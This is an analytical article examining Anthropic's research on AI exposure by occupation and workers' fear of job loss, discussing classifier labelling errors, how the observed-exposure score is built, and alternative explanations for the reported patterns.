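Job threat is really three times as common in the second occupation as in the first, but the measured rate is only about twice as high, mostly because of false alarms. They add roughly the same number of people to both groups, which distorts the rate much more where there are few real cases. Nearly half of the people flagged in the first occupation are flagged by mistake, even though the classifier labels about 97% of all interviews correctly.

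With these error rates, the measured percentage is 2 plus 0.78 times the true one, so a true gap of 6 percentage points would be measured as about 4.7. If Claude's mistakes were equally common in every occupation, the true gap in job threat between more and less exposed occupations would be larger than the one Anthropic reported.

Classification mistakes that are more common in one occupation than in another can make equal rates look different. In a variation on the invented example, 5% of interviews in each occupation contain a real job threat, and the classifier again catches 80% of them. But it wrongly flags 1% of the remaining interviews with teachers and 5% of those with programmers. The measured rates are then about 5% for teachers and 8.8% for programmers, although the true rates are identical.

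A programmer may remark cheerfully that Claude now writes most of their code, and a classifier could take this to mean that AI has substantially reduced their role. A teacher is less likely to say anything similar. Programmers may also have more to say about whether AI will replace programmers, even if they don't expect to be replaced themselves.

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) documents a mistake of this second kind in a different project. A language model coding passages of text found more positive cases for several categories than expected from a hand-labeled test set. One of the researchers then checked a random 60 flagged passages for each category and found two recurring errors. In one of them, the model flagged passages that merely discussed a criterion, for example by debating its relevance, when the category was meant for passages that used the criterion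 to justify a judgment.

A model's errors in labelling text can be random, such as inconsistent readings of an ambiguous remark, or systematic, leaning the same way each time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several sources of systematic error, including lower accuracy for particular linguistic styles or demographic groups. In a study covering 70 languages, Claude may well pick up hints about someone's job more reliably in English than in a language less common in its training data. The guide also warns that errors can bias results even when accuracy is high. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues that such errors can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse a relationship between variables.

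None of these papers tested Anthropic's classifiers, so they don't show which direction Claude's mistakes took. They do show that labeling errors could have made the April findings look either stronger or weaker than they are.

### Whether anyone checked Claude's labels

Neither article reports how often Claude's labels matched those of human readers, but Anthropic acknowledges that its inferences about occupation, career stage and other variables could be wrong.

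Anthropic has reported such a check before, in a June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude. It had three people label 11 conversations independently, discuss their disagreements and agree on common labels. They then independently labeled a total of 100 conversations, and Anthropic compared their labels with Claude's. Those labels covered things like the type of conversation and whether Claude had pushed back against the user, so Claude may do better or worse at judging whether someone expects to lose their job.

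An agreement rate alone would not show how well Claude identified job threats. If 5% of respondents expressed one, a program that answered "no" every time would agree with human readers in 95% of cases while missing every respondent who did. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which examines bias in labels from language models, similarly argues that overall accuracy can hide errors that lean in one direction. To judge the April comparisons, a reader would need to know what share of the real cases Claude found and what share of the others it wrongly flagged, separately for more and less exposed occupations. Anthropic could estimate both by having people code a sample of interviews from each group without seeing Claude's labels.

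Some of Anthropic's choices were sound. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends letting a model answer that it cannot judge, and having it find evidence before it gives a numerical score. Anthropic kept a group for people who gave no clear indication about productivity, and for job threat it had Claude identify quotes and interpret them. The same paper advises researchers to compare several models and to reconsider any category the models keep disagreeing about. Neither of Anthropic's articles mentions such a comparison. For job threat, models would most likely disagree about the near-term condition, since they could easily differ on whether a software engineer who expects to lose their job "eventually" meets it.

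## How Anthropic measures a job's exposure to AI

The April report compares occupations by the share of interviewees in each who reported a job threat and by observed exposure, a percentage that Massenkoff and McCrory calculated for each occupation in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They wanted to know which tasks people were already giving Claude at work, out of those a language model could speed up, and how often Claude did them without much human involvement.

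### The three inputs

The tasks come from O\*NET, a database of American occupations sponsored by the U.S. Department of Labor. It lists each occupation's tasks in short statements, such as "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". Workers report how important each task is in their job, and trained analysts review the answers, according to *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026). Massenkoff and McCrory used around 800 occupations. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) count 18,796 tasks in a recent version of the database, or about 20 per occupation.

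Massenkoff and McCrory measured usage with two Economic Index datasets, from August and November 2025, shortly before the interviews. The datasets cover conversations on the Claude site and API traffic from companies' own software. Where several O\*NET tasks were nearly identical, the researchers split the count among them.

The remaining input is a set of ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. The resulting score, β, is 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, such as a tool for looking up information, and 0 if it could not do so at all. The ratings are based on a model that could read at most 2,000 words at once and knew nothing about recent events.

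These ratings are the basis of theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up in principle. The ratings fit actual use quite well. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, tasks with a β of 1 made up 68% of Claude usage across four Economic Index reports, and tasks with a β of 0 made up only 3%. But many feasible tasks hardly appear in the data. The drug refill task has a β of 1, yet Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it. They suggest that legal constraints or the need for particular software or human review can limit use even where the model is good enough.

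### From tasks to a percentage

A task counts as covered if its β is at least 0.5 and the data contain at least 100 instances of people using Claude for it at work. That threshold is about 0.0025% of the traffic, according to Mouchel and colleagues, who restate the formula, so the data must hold roughly four million instances in all. Each covered task gets a weight, α, between 0.5 and 1. Use in which a person works with Claude counts half, and fully automated use, including much of the API traffic, counts in full. The last step is to average over the whole occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take more time:

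Coverage of a task = α if β ≥ 0.5 and work uses ≥ 100; otherwise 0

Observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × coverage) over all tasks

Suppose, as an invented example, that a club secretary has five tasks and that α rises linearly with the automated share of use, from 0.5 at 0% to 1 at 100%.

| Task | Share of time | β | Work uses | Automated share | Coverage | Adds to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
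| Answer members' emails | 30% | 1 | 5,000 | 60% | 0.8 | 24 points |
| Write the newsletter | 20% | 1 | 900 | 0% | 0.5 | 10 points |
| Check invoices | 10% | 0.5 | 400 | 100% | 1 | 10 points |
| Update the member database | 20% | 0.5 | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 points |
| Set up the hall for events | 20% | 0 | 150 | 0% | 0 | 0 points |

The secretary's observed exposure is 44%. The database task adds nothing because it has too few uses, and setting up the hall adds nothing because its β is too low, even though people asked Claude about it 150 times. Theoretical exposure would be 80%, which includes every task except setting up the hall. A β of 0.5 is enough to pass, so checking invoices isn't penalized for needing extra software.

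In the April report, Massenkoff and Huang describe observed exposure more loosely, as the percentage of a job's tasks for which Claude is used. For the club secretary, that would be 60% if only covered tasks counted and 100% if any use counted. This description is easier to read, but it leaves out the half weight. A score of 44% could mean that Claude does 44% of the work on its own or that it helps people with 88% of it, which are very different situations for someone worried about their job.

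The threshold also makes the score change in jumps. With 40 more uses, the database task would pass the threshold and raise the secretary's exposure by 15 points, while another 5,000 emails would change nothing. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgment calls, including what counts as significant use and how much more automation should count. They report that the ranking of jobs hardly changes under many alternative choices. This supports comparisons of the most and least exposed quarters of jobs, which depend only on the ranking. It gives less support to claims about the effect of a 10-point rise in exposure, because the size of a point depends on the weights.

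According to Mouchel and colleagues, Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate the time shares rather than measuring them directly. Errors in these estimates could greatly change the measured exposure of some occupations. For example, *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), which uses a different method, finds that 37% of an actuary's tasks are highly exposed to AI but that these tasks take up 89% of the actuary's time.

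### Which jobs score high and low

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, mainly because companies increasingly send this kind of work to Claude through the API. Data entry keyers, who mainly read documents and type in their contents, are at 67%. Financial analysts are also among the most exposed.

Such scores are rare. Yin and Ogut (2026), who examine the measure in detail in *Who Uses AI?*, report an average of only about 8% across occupations. Mouchel and colleagues found that just 7.6% of the tasks they could match had any coverage. When Hyman and colleagues applied the scores to unemployment claims in California, the most exposed quarter of claims began at a score of 9.6%. A "highly exposed" worker in a study like theirs may therefore be in an occupation where Claude covers about a tenth of the work.

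30% of American workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. Their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to pass the threshold. Low scores are expected because most of this work is physical, but a zero doesn't mean that nobody in the job uses AI. If a cook plans menus with Claude, that doesn't affect the score unless enough others do the same.

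Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with zero exposure, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the zero-exposure group. The share of women was also 16 percentage points higher in the most exposed quarter. Any comparison of worry between these groups therefore also compares people with different educations and incomes.

Massenkoff and McCrory compare theoretical with observed exposure for broad groups of occupations. In computer and mathematical work, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Office and administrative work has a theoretical exposure of 90%.

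The theoretical figures apparently give full credit to tasks with a β of 0.5. Hyman and colleagues give such tasks half credit and get 58% for general office clerks, 64% for secretaries and 80% for bookkeeping clerks, so office work as a whole could hardly average 90% with half credit. Their study also weights tasks by importance rather than time, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

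Massenkoff and McCrory take the gap between 94% and 33% as a sign of how far AI is from reaching its potential. Part of the gap follows from the formula, though. If people used Claude for every feasible task in computer and mathematical work, but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would still be only 47%. The gap also depends on how much credit to give tasks that require software nobody had built when Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle that choice, and they found that it determines whether their own index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do.

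### Only Claude, and only Claude's customers

Observed exposure leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT, Copilot or specialized products. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who may use legal research services with built-in AI. Their AI use would then barely appear in Claude's data, making their occupation look less exposed than it is.

Claude's customers are also far from typical of the workforce. Yin and Ogut calculate that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of conversations on the Claude site and 52% of API traffic in early 2026. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations on the site. A task needs 100 uses to count, so tasks in a large occupation that often uses Claude reach the threshold easily, while equally suitable tasks may not if the occupation is small or rarely uses Claude.

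Yin and Ogut tried to correct for this by scaling each occupation's score from its share of Claude conversations to its share of employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries as the most exposed jobs, with statistical assistants falling 340 places.

Yin and Ogut identify a real problem, but their correction probably goes too far. They treat observed exposure as if it grew in proportion to the number of conversations. One version they rebuilt with newer data gives an occupation a score of 107%, which the published formula can't produce. Under that formula, a task's coverage stops rising once the task reaches 100 uses, so dividing the programmers' score by their heavy presence on Claude removes an advantage that the threshold had already limited.

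The bias towards Claude's customers also matters less for the April report than it would for a study of the whole workforce. The respondents were Claude users, so how people use Claude in a given line of work is some evidence of the respondents' surroundings. But Anthropic didn't offer the interview to business accounts or through the API, and API traffic accounts for much of customer service's high score. An employer can raise the score of customer service representatives by connecting a help desk to Claude, even if none of the representatives use Claude themselves.

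Sorting conversations into tasks adds another error. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the sorting software usually has no information about the user's occupation and tends to pick generic tasks. It assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists for occupations that together employ only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit text do it as part of another task, such as preparing a report. In Claude's data, the same tendency would attribute accountants' and teachers' work to editors or programmers. Counting only work-related use excludes hobbyists but still includes accountants who write a bit of code for their jobs.

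O\*NET also describes American jobs, whereas more than 70% of respondents lived outside North America. A secretary abroad whose office keeps its records on paper spends the day differently from an American secretary but gets the same score. If these mismatches are unrelated to worry, they mostly add noise, which would make a link between exposure and worry look weaker than it is. Massenkoff and McCrory say others could extend the measure to different countries, and they intend to apply it to new settings.

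Even within one country, occupation is a poor predictor of what a particular person does. In the American survey by Bick and colleagues, occupation explained less than 20% of the variation in who used generative AI at work.

Finally, the β ratings date from 2023, so using Claude for a task that Eloundou and colleagues considered out of reach then can't raise the score, even if that use is now routine. Such tasks made up only 3% of usage by the end of 2025, though the share could grow as models improve. Observed exposure also doesn't account for whether Claude did the task well. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report used a different measure of job exposure that did include Claude's success rate, and it too put data entry keyers among the occupations where Claude could do large parts of the job.

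### Whether other measures rank jobs alike

Like observed exposure, other measures show desk work as more exposed than manual work, but the measures differ on many individual occupations. The results depend heavily on how a measure is built. Anthropic's earlier measure scored each occupation based on its share of all Claude conversations. In data from December 2024 and January 2025, data entry keyers had 0.02% and programmers had 6.16%, according to Hyman and colleagues. The new measure puts the two only eight points apart. The percentages mean different things, but data entry keyers went from barely registering to being one of the most exposed occupations, probably because the new measure includes API traffic and is based on the share of the job Claude covers instead of how popular the job's tasks are.

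A survey by Bick and colleagues provides a check from outside the AI companies. It asked American workers whether they used generative AI in their job, and 81% of programmers said they did, which fits their place at the top of Anthropic's list. The figures for customer service representatives (30%) and data entry keyers (27%) fit the list much less well.

Anthropic's scores for these jobs may still be right. Workers can only report AI that they use themselves, and when software takes over a task entirely, there may be no worker left to report it. Observed exposure may be a better sign of a threat to people's jobs than the survey, which is a better measure of how familiar they are with AI.

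The correlations below show how closely several measures agree across occupations, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

| Comparison | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| β and Anthropic's earlier usage measure | Hyman and colleagues | 0.55 |
| β and workers' reports of using AI | Bick and colleagues | 0.63 |
| Measures from Claude and Copilot data, including observed exposure, and workers' reports | Yin and Ogut | 0.41 at most |
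| Observed exposure before and after scaling to the workforce | Yin and Ogut | 0.78 |

The ratings that people and GPT-4 made in 2023 match workers' reports better than usage-based measures do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Yin and Ogut used an earlier and smaller round of the same survey, from late 2024, and small samples lower a correlation. Still, nothing here suggests that conversation logs are a more accurate guide than those ratings to who uses AI at work.

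Massenkoff and McCrory also compare observed exposure with official U.S. projections of employment growth between 2024 and 2034. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, an occupation's projected growth is 0.6 points lower, a relationship they call slight. β alone shows no such pattern. The relationship also depends on the measure used. When Yin and Ogut put other measures into the same calculation, higher exposure in Copilot data also went with lower projected growth, but higher exposure in ChatGPT data and in workers' own reports went with higher growth.

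### Updates since March 2026

Massenkoff and McCrory planned to add new usage data over time and suggested that the β ratings could be updated too. Anthropic has since published newer usage data, starting with an Economic Index release on March 24, 2026 that covers the models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In November, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) still used the March exposure scores, combining them with an August 2026 version of O\*NET, although the usage data behind the scores was by then about a year old.

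It is unclear how much a refresh would change the results. Yin and Ogut compared occupations' shares of Claude conversations in the first and fifth Economic Index datasets, 14 months apart. The rankings had a correlation of 0.85, but 42% of occupations had moved to a different quarter. Observed exposure should be more stable because it depends on a threshold rather than shares of conversations, but some occupations near the boundary between two quarters would probably still move across it.

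## Worry about job loss in more and less exposed occupations

Respondents reported a job threat more often in occupations with high observed exposure, where Claude does more of the work. In Massenkoff and Huang's straight-line fit across occupations, the share of respondents who reported a job threat rises by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. Respondents in the most exposed quarter were three times as likely to report a job threat as those in the least exposed quarter.

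Elementary school teachers were less worried about AI displacing them than software engineers were. Ninzaverse, a newsletter that discusses the chart, also lists web developers among the worried occupations and clergy among the unworried ones.

Massenkoff and Huang's article doesn't give the number of respondents in each occupation or a margin of error for the line, so the rates for single occupations could be quite imprecise. If the sample included 200 clergy and 5% of them reported a job threat, the margin of error would be about 3 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 5,000 software developers and the same 5% rate, the margin would be about 0.6 points. The article also doesn't give a number for how closely the occupations follow the line, so some may lie far from it.

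### How common job threat was

The slope and the ratio together give a rough estimate of how many people reported a job threat. Observed exposure ranges from zero in many manual occupations to 75% for computer programmers. On a straight line, the rate of job threat would be about 9.8 points higher at 75% than at zero, so the rates in the most and least exposed quarters would differ by at most that much. If the rate in the most exposed quarter is three times the rate in the least exposed quarter, the difference is twice the lower rate. The lower rate is then at most 4.9% and the higher one at most 14.6%, both well below the one fifth who voiced displacement concern.

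The rates would reach these upper limits only if everyone in the most exposed quarter were a computer programmer. The table shows the rates for lower average exposures in that quarter, still assuming that the least exposed quarter has no exposure.

| Average exposure of the most exposed quarter | Job threat in the least exposed quarter | Job threat in the most exposed quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
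| 45% | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| 75% | 4.9% | 14.6% |

An average exposure between 30% and 45% seems most realistic for the most exposed quarter of respondents. *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, a website that charts Anthropic's scores for 756 occupations, gives an average of 7.7% and shows only 35 occupations at 40% or more. If every occupation counted equally, the most exposed quarter could average at most 31%, four times the overall average. The average among respondents could be higher because so many programmers use Claude, but computer and mathematical occupations as a whole score only 33%. So probably 2% to 3% of the least exposed quarter reported a job threat, compared with 6% to 9% of the most exposed quarter.

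This is an inference, not a published result. It combines a line fitted to occupations with a ratio that apparently compares people, so the two may not fit together exactly. But other figures are in the same range. According to Ninzaverse, the April report's chart of job threat by career stage shows about 8% for early-career respondents and 4% for senior ones. Anthropic's later survey asked about job loss directly and found that 10% of users thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. Of those, 38% attributed this to AI, or about 4% of everyone surveyed.

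At these rates, a threefold difference is about 4 to 6 people in 100. More than nine in ten people in the most exposed quarter did not report a job threat, though some may have felt one without mentioning it.

### Why the March report found little difference

In March, Huang and colleagues wrote that worry about displacement was "spread fairly evenly across job categories", while the April report found a threefold difference. The results differ because the two reports counted different things.

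Most worry about displacement was probably not about respondents' own jobs. If about 5% of respondents reported a job threat and 20% voiced displacement concern, roughly three quarters of the concerned were thinking of other people, the economy or a more distant future. Suppose 15% of people in every occupation have only these general worries, and another 3% in the least exposed quarter and 9% in the most exposed quarter report a job threat. The totals would be 18% and 24%. A researcher could fairly call that an even spread, although job threat would be three times as common in the most exposed quarter.

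Users in Anthropic's later survey were also more worried, on average, about other people losing their jobs than about losing their own, which suggests that the two fears are quite separate. More than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%.

The March job categories were also broad. Institutional employees, for example, include programmers and receptionists as well as school caretakers, so high and low rates average out within the group. Comparing people by observed exposure separates these occupations.

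The March results varied by occupation even among people who spoke from experience. Among freelance creatives, 17% said AI was already making their living precarious. Among all respondents, 4% had experienced displacement or seen it happen, though the two figures may not refer to the same harm. Rates were low among institutional employees, especially academics. Job threat includes people who said AI was already replacing their role, so it would capture many of the freelancers.

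### Whether worry follows the use of AI

Massenkoff and Huang conclude that "people's intuitions track the usage data", and they see the pattern as consistent with broad awareness of how AI is spreading. Anthropic's later survey gives this some support, since users in occupations with higher observed exposure reported that AI could already do a larger share of their work tasks entirely on its own. They seem to notice that AI can do more of their work, but that doesn't prove this is why they worry more, because other explanations would produce the same pattern.

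Worry may follow what AI can do, regardless of how much people use it. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), American workers estimated their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 21% in occupations with higher theoretical exposure, a measure that includes no usage data, and 16% in the others. Theoretical and observed exposure are both higher for desk jobs than for manual jobs, so either would correlate with worry if office workers were simply more worried than manual workers. Comparing occupations with similar theoretical exposure but different observed exposure would help show whether worry follows what AI can do or how much people use it.

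The difference Hartley and colleagues found is also much smaller than threefold. Their figures are average probabilities, not shares of people, and they split workers into two groups instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. But one would also expect a smaller difference if many people in less exposed occupations have worries they mention only when asked.

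Claude partly inferred occupations from people's last use of a chatbot, so use of AI could affect both their recorded occupation and their worry. A landscaper who codes in the evening, for example, might be misclassified as a programmer and also worry more after seeing how well AI writes code. But job threat covers only the respondent's own role, and this person is unlikely to say that AI is replacing landscapers. Counting such people as programmers would lower the programmers' rate of job threat and make the link between exposure and worry look weaker than it is.

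People can also reveal their occupation when they describe their worry. A teacher who fears that AI will replace teachers has told the interviewer what they do, while an unworried teacher may not mention their work. Programmers are more likely to reveal their occupation in their first answer, whether they are worried or not. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 1,000 teachers and 90 of 1,000 programmers report a job threat, and that Claude can infer the occupation of all the programmers and all the worried teachers, but of only half the other teachers. The measured rate would be 9% for programmers and 30 out of 515, or 5.8%, for teachers. The programmers' rate would look about one and a half times as high as the teachers', when it is actually three times as high.

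The summary on Fabio Giglietto's website mentions a check on the roughly 11% of respondents who stated their occupation, but does not give the result. This check would remove most of the wrong guesses about occupation. With about 2,200 people in each quarter and rates of 2% and 6%, the 4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so chance alone could hardly explain it. The check would not correct for worried people being more likely to mention their jobs.

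People may also have picked up their worry from the news or from colleagues. Journalists and executives often use programming as an example of work that AI can take over, and programmers discuss this a lot online. A programmer whose employer bans AI could be just as worried as one who uses it all day. If so, worry would still be higher in occupations with more AI use, but we could infer little from it about how AI had affected the worried people's own work.

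One way to test this would be to look at occupations where the amount of publicity about AI differs from the amount of use. Truck drivers, for example, have heard for years that self-driving vehicles will replace them, but Claude can do very little of their work. If news coverage is the main cause of worry, truck drivers should report more job threat than their observed exposure predicts.

Publicity about exposure scores will be a bigger problem for later studies. After Anthropic released its scores in March 2026, Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* wrongly described them as the "observed probability of a job being replaced by AI". Programmers who read that their probability is 75% may well be alarmed, which could affect their answers in later surveys.

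Differences between countries could explain part of the pattern, but probably not most of it. In the March report, concern about jobs and the economy ranged from 15.9% in Central Asia to 24.6% in North America, a ratio of about 1.5. If job threat varies by region about as much, where respondents live could not by itself produce a threefold difference, even if all the most exposed respondents lived in North America and all the least exposed in Central Asia. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because users in lower-income countries were more worried about job loss in the later survey, whereas poorer regions were less concerned about jobs and the economy in March.

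Age is similar, to the extent that career stage indicates it. The rates were 8% for early-career respondents and 4% for senior ones, so career stage could at most double the rate. If, more realistically, 60% of the most exposed group and 30% of the least exposed group were early in their careers and the rest were senior, career stage alone would produce rates of 6.4% and 5.2%. The effects of country and career stage could still add to each other and to those of the other explanations, and Massenkoff and Huang's article includes no comparison that holds them constant.

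### Differences between people in the same occupation

Massenkoff and Huang write that a respondent was more concerned about AI when observed exposure "for that respondent" was higher. Observed exposure is scored by occupation, so every computer programmer gets 75%, whether they hand most of their work to Claude or use it only for recipes. The result doesn't show whether people who use AI more are more worried than colleagues who use it less. In the invented example below, the people who use it more are less worried.

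| Invented example | Heavy AI users with a job threat | Light AI users with a job threat | Everyone with a job threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 64 of 800 (8%) | 26 of 200 (13%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
| Teachers | 2 of 200 (1%) | 28 of 800 (3.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

Programmers use AI more than people in the other occupation, and worry about job loss is three times as common among them. But within each occupation, heavy users are less worried than light users. Anyone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that people become more worried as they use AI more.

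Research on individuals has had mixed results. Hartley and colleagues compared AI users in the same broad occupational group, adjusting for age, education, gender and race. Those who used AI for ten more hours a week rated their chance of losing their job to AI 3.2 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that people learn what AI can do by using it. Causation could also run the other way, if people who fear for their jobs use AI more to keep up.

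In Anthropic's later survey, by contrast, people with a larger share of automated sessions, in which they handed the task over to Claude, were more optimistic about AI's effect on their job security over the next year. Anthropic measured this share in a random sample of up to 20 sessions per user. The result changed little when Anthropic accounted for how long people had been using Claude. Perhaps people who feel secure are more willing to hand over whole tasks.

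Both results can be right because they measure different things. A person may spend 20 hours a week working through problems with AI and rarely hand over a whole task, or may delegate everything and spend only an hour a week on it. The surveys also asked different questions. Hartley and colleagues asked about the chance of losing one's job to AI, while Anthropic asked whether AI's effect on job security would be positive.

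The tasks people use AI for may matter as much as how often they use it. Hartley and colleagues divided workers who use AI into a more fearful and a less fearful half. Writing was more common in the less fearful half (48.5% compared with 33.9%), and programming was more common in the more fearful half (16.9% compared with 12.8%). This comparison doesn't adjust for occupation, so it may partly reflect programmers being more worried than other workers. But Hartley and colleagues also give a plausible explanation, which is that people who use AI for drafting see it as a help with their own work, while those who watch it do a central part of their job see that it could replace them. A programmer who uses AI only to write emails may therefore worry less than one who uses it to write code, even though both have the same observed exposure.

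## Worry by career stage and by how much AI speeds up work

Massenkoff and Huang found that early-career respondents were "much more likely" than senior ones to fear for their own jobs. Ninzaverse, describing their chart, gives the shares as about 8% and 4%. Chance can't explain a gap of that size, because even if only 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 people with an inferred career stage were early in their careers, the margin of error on the 8% would be about 0.8 percentage points.

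### Who counted as early-career or senior

The bigger problem is that Claude counted running a business as a sign of seniority when it sorted people by career stage, so the senior group includes people whom no employer can lay off. There may be many of them, since Anthropic notes that most respondents in management occupations were entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business.

As a hypothetical example, half of the senior group might be business owners, 2% of whom report a job threat, and the other half employees, 6% of whom do. The senior rate would then be 4%, as in the chart. Senior employees would be only 2 points below the early-career group, so half of the published gap would come from including business owners.

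Owners are also at risk. A freelancer loses income when clients switch to AI, often sooner than an employee would lose a job, because a client can just stop ordering.

Students could distort the comparison in the other direction, since a mention of homework put people in the early-career group and students may have no job for AI to replace. If a quarter of the early-career group were students and none of them reported a job threat, the rate among those with jobs would be almost 11%. But Claude may have counted students' fears for the profession they were training for as a job threat, which would raise the early-career rate. It is hard to say whether the true gap between junior and senior employees is larger or smaller than the published one without knowing how many owners and students there were.

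Differences in occupation are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 9% of people in highly exposed jobs and 3% of everyone else reported a job threat, whatever their career stage, 83% of the early-career group would have to be in highly exposed jobs to produce its 8% rate, and only 17% of the senior group to produce its 4% rate.

Anthropic's June survey, which asked people directly, also provides some support. According to IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, people new to working life were the most anxious about AI replacing them and also handed it the largest share of their tasks.

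The kind of work young people do is a better explanation for their greater worry than the number of working years they have left. Job threat covers only what is happening now or likely to happen soon, so a longer remaining career shouldn't matter much. Juniors often carry out tasks that someone else has defined, and language models are good at many of these. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, which are harder to demonstrate in a first job, relative to technical expertise and implementation. Junior respondents were also less likely to say that they personally benefited from AI, and Massenkoff and Huang link their worry to early signs of slower hiring of young workers.

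### Worry at both ends of the speed scale

Massenkoff and Huang also calculated the share of people who reported a job threat at each level of the seven-point speedup scale. The result was U-shaped. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to report a threat, and among everyone else, the share rose steadily with speedup. The article's text gives no percentages for each level, but Ninzaverse describes the bar for "much faster" as the tallest in the chart.

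The left side of the U probably rests on far fewer people than the right. Only about 3% of respondents reported a negative or neutral effect on their productivity, and the group that AI slowed down is likely to be similarly small. If that group had 500 people and 8% of them reported a job threat, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points, compared with about 0.5 points for a group of 10,000 at the same rate. The rise from "no change" to "much faster" is therefore probably the more reliable part of the finding, at least with respect to sampling error.

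### Why artists and writers worry about a tool they find useless

Massenkoff and Huang use creative workers to explain the worry among people AI slowed down. Some artists and writers found AI too rigid to help with their own work, but feared that its spread in their field would make work harder to find. The Decoder's *Claude survey* describes them as feeling limited and threatened. Ninzaverse says the people AI slowed down were mostly creative workers, but Massenkoff and Huang mention them only as an example.

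These two complaints are compatible because the artist and the client want different things. An illustrator might charge $300 for a picture that takes her six hours. If she tries an image generator and spends seven hours correcting the result, she goes back to drawing by hand. Her client, who needs something to put above a blog post, gets an adequate picture from the same program for a few cents and no longer hires her. The visual effects artist who lost small projects to video generators described much the same thing.

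There is some evidence that such fears are realistic. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on career advice, cites research finding that freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21% between 2023 and 2025. The drop is consistent with clients replacing some freelancers with AI, but the figure combines two fields, and postings can fall for other reasons, such as a weak economy.

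Attitudes toward AI could also produce the left side of the U. A person who dislikes AI may be quick to call it both useless and dangerous, whatever has happened to their income. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether the worried artists had lost commissions.

### Why faster work may put a job in doubt

On the right side, Massenkoff and Huang suggest that when the time a person needs for their tasks shrinks quickly, the future of the role may become more uncertain. One accountant they interviewed had built a tool that cut a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes. If that task had filled 20 hours of a 40-hour week, it would now take two and a half. The employer could give the accountant other work for the 17.5 hours freed, or could decide that one accountant can now do the work of two.

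How employers use the time AI saves depends partly on how they organize jobs. People at 58 companies that use Claude told Anthropic that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. So an employee whose tasks have sped up may expect their role to change without knowing whether they will keep it.

Many people seem to base their expectations for the wider economy on their own work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap* and found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, even though the staff expected far more AI progress. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current job.

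### When faster work means more jobs

Faster work doesn't have to mean fewer jobs. If it makes a product cheaper, people may buy more of it, and the extra sales may require more workers than the time savings make unnecessary. The number of jobs changes as follows:

Jobs after = jobs before × (growth in output ÷ growth in output per worker)

In the imaginary cases below, AI doubles what each person can produce, and competition halves the price.

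| | Annual accounts | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before | 10 accountants | 10 developers |
| Output per person | 100 a year, then 200 | 10 a year, then 20 |
| Price | $1,000, then $500 | $10,000, then $5,000 |
| Total sales | 1,000 a year, then 1,200 | 100 a year, then 300 |
| Staff needed after | 6 accountants | 15 developers |

A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they become, so sales grow by 20% and four accountants lose their jobs. But many small shops that could not afford a website for $10,000 will buy one for $5,000, so sales triple, creating jobs for five more developers. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. If producers pass on the whole saving to customers, employment grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. It is about 0.3 for the accounts and 1.6 for the websites.

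Developers don't benefit if the firm keeps its price at $10,000. The firm would still sell 100 websites but need only five developers, and it would keep the savings as profit.

Customers may also use AI to do the work themselves, so a scope gain for one person can mean lost business for another. The delivery driver who was setting up an online shop with Claude might otherwise have paid a developer to build it. If customers built 200 of the 300 websites on their own, the other 100 would again need only five developers.

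Very large speedups are harder to offset with higher sales. If AI did 90% of a job and the worker spent the whole day on the remaining 10%, each worker could produce ten times as much. Sales would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, which is easier to imagine for software than for tax returns.

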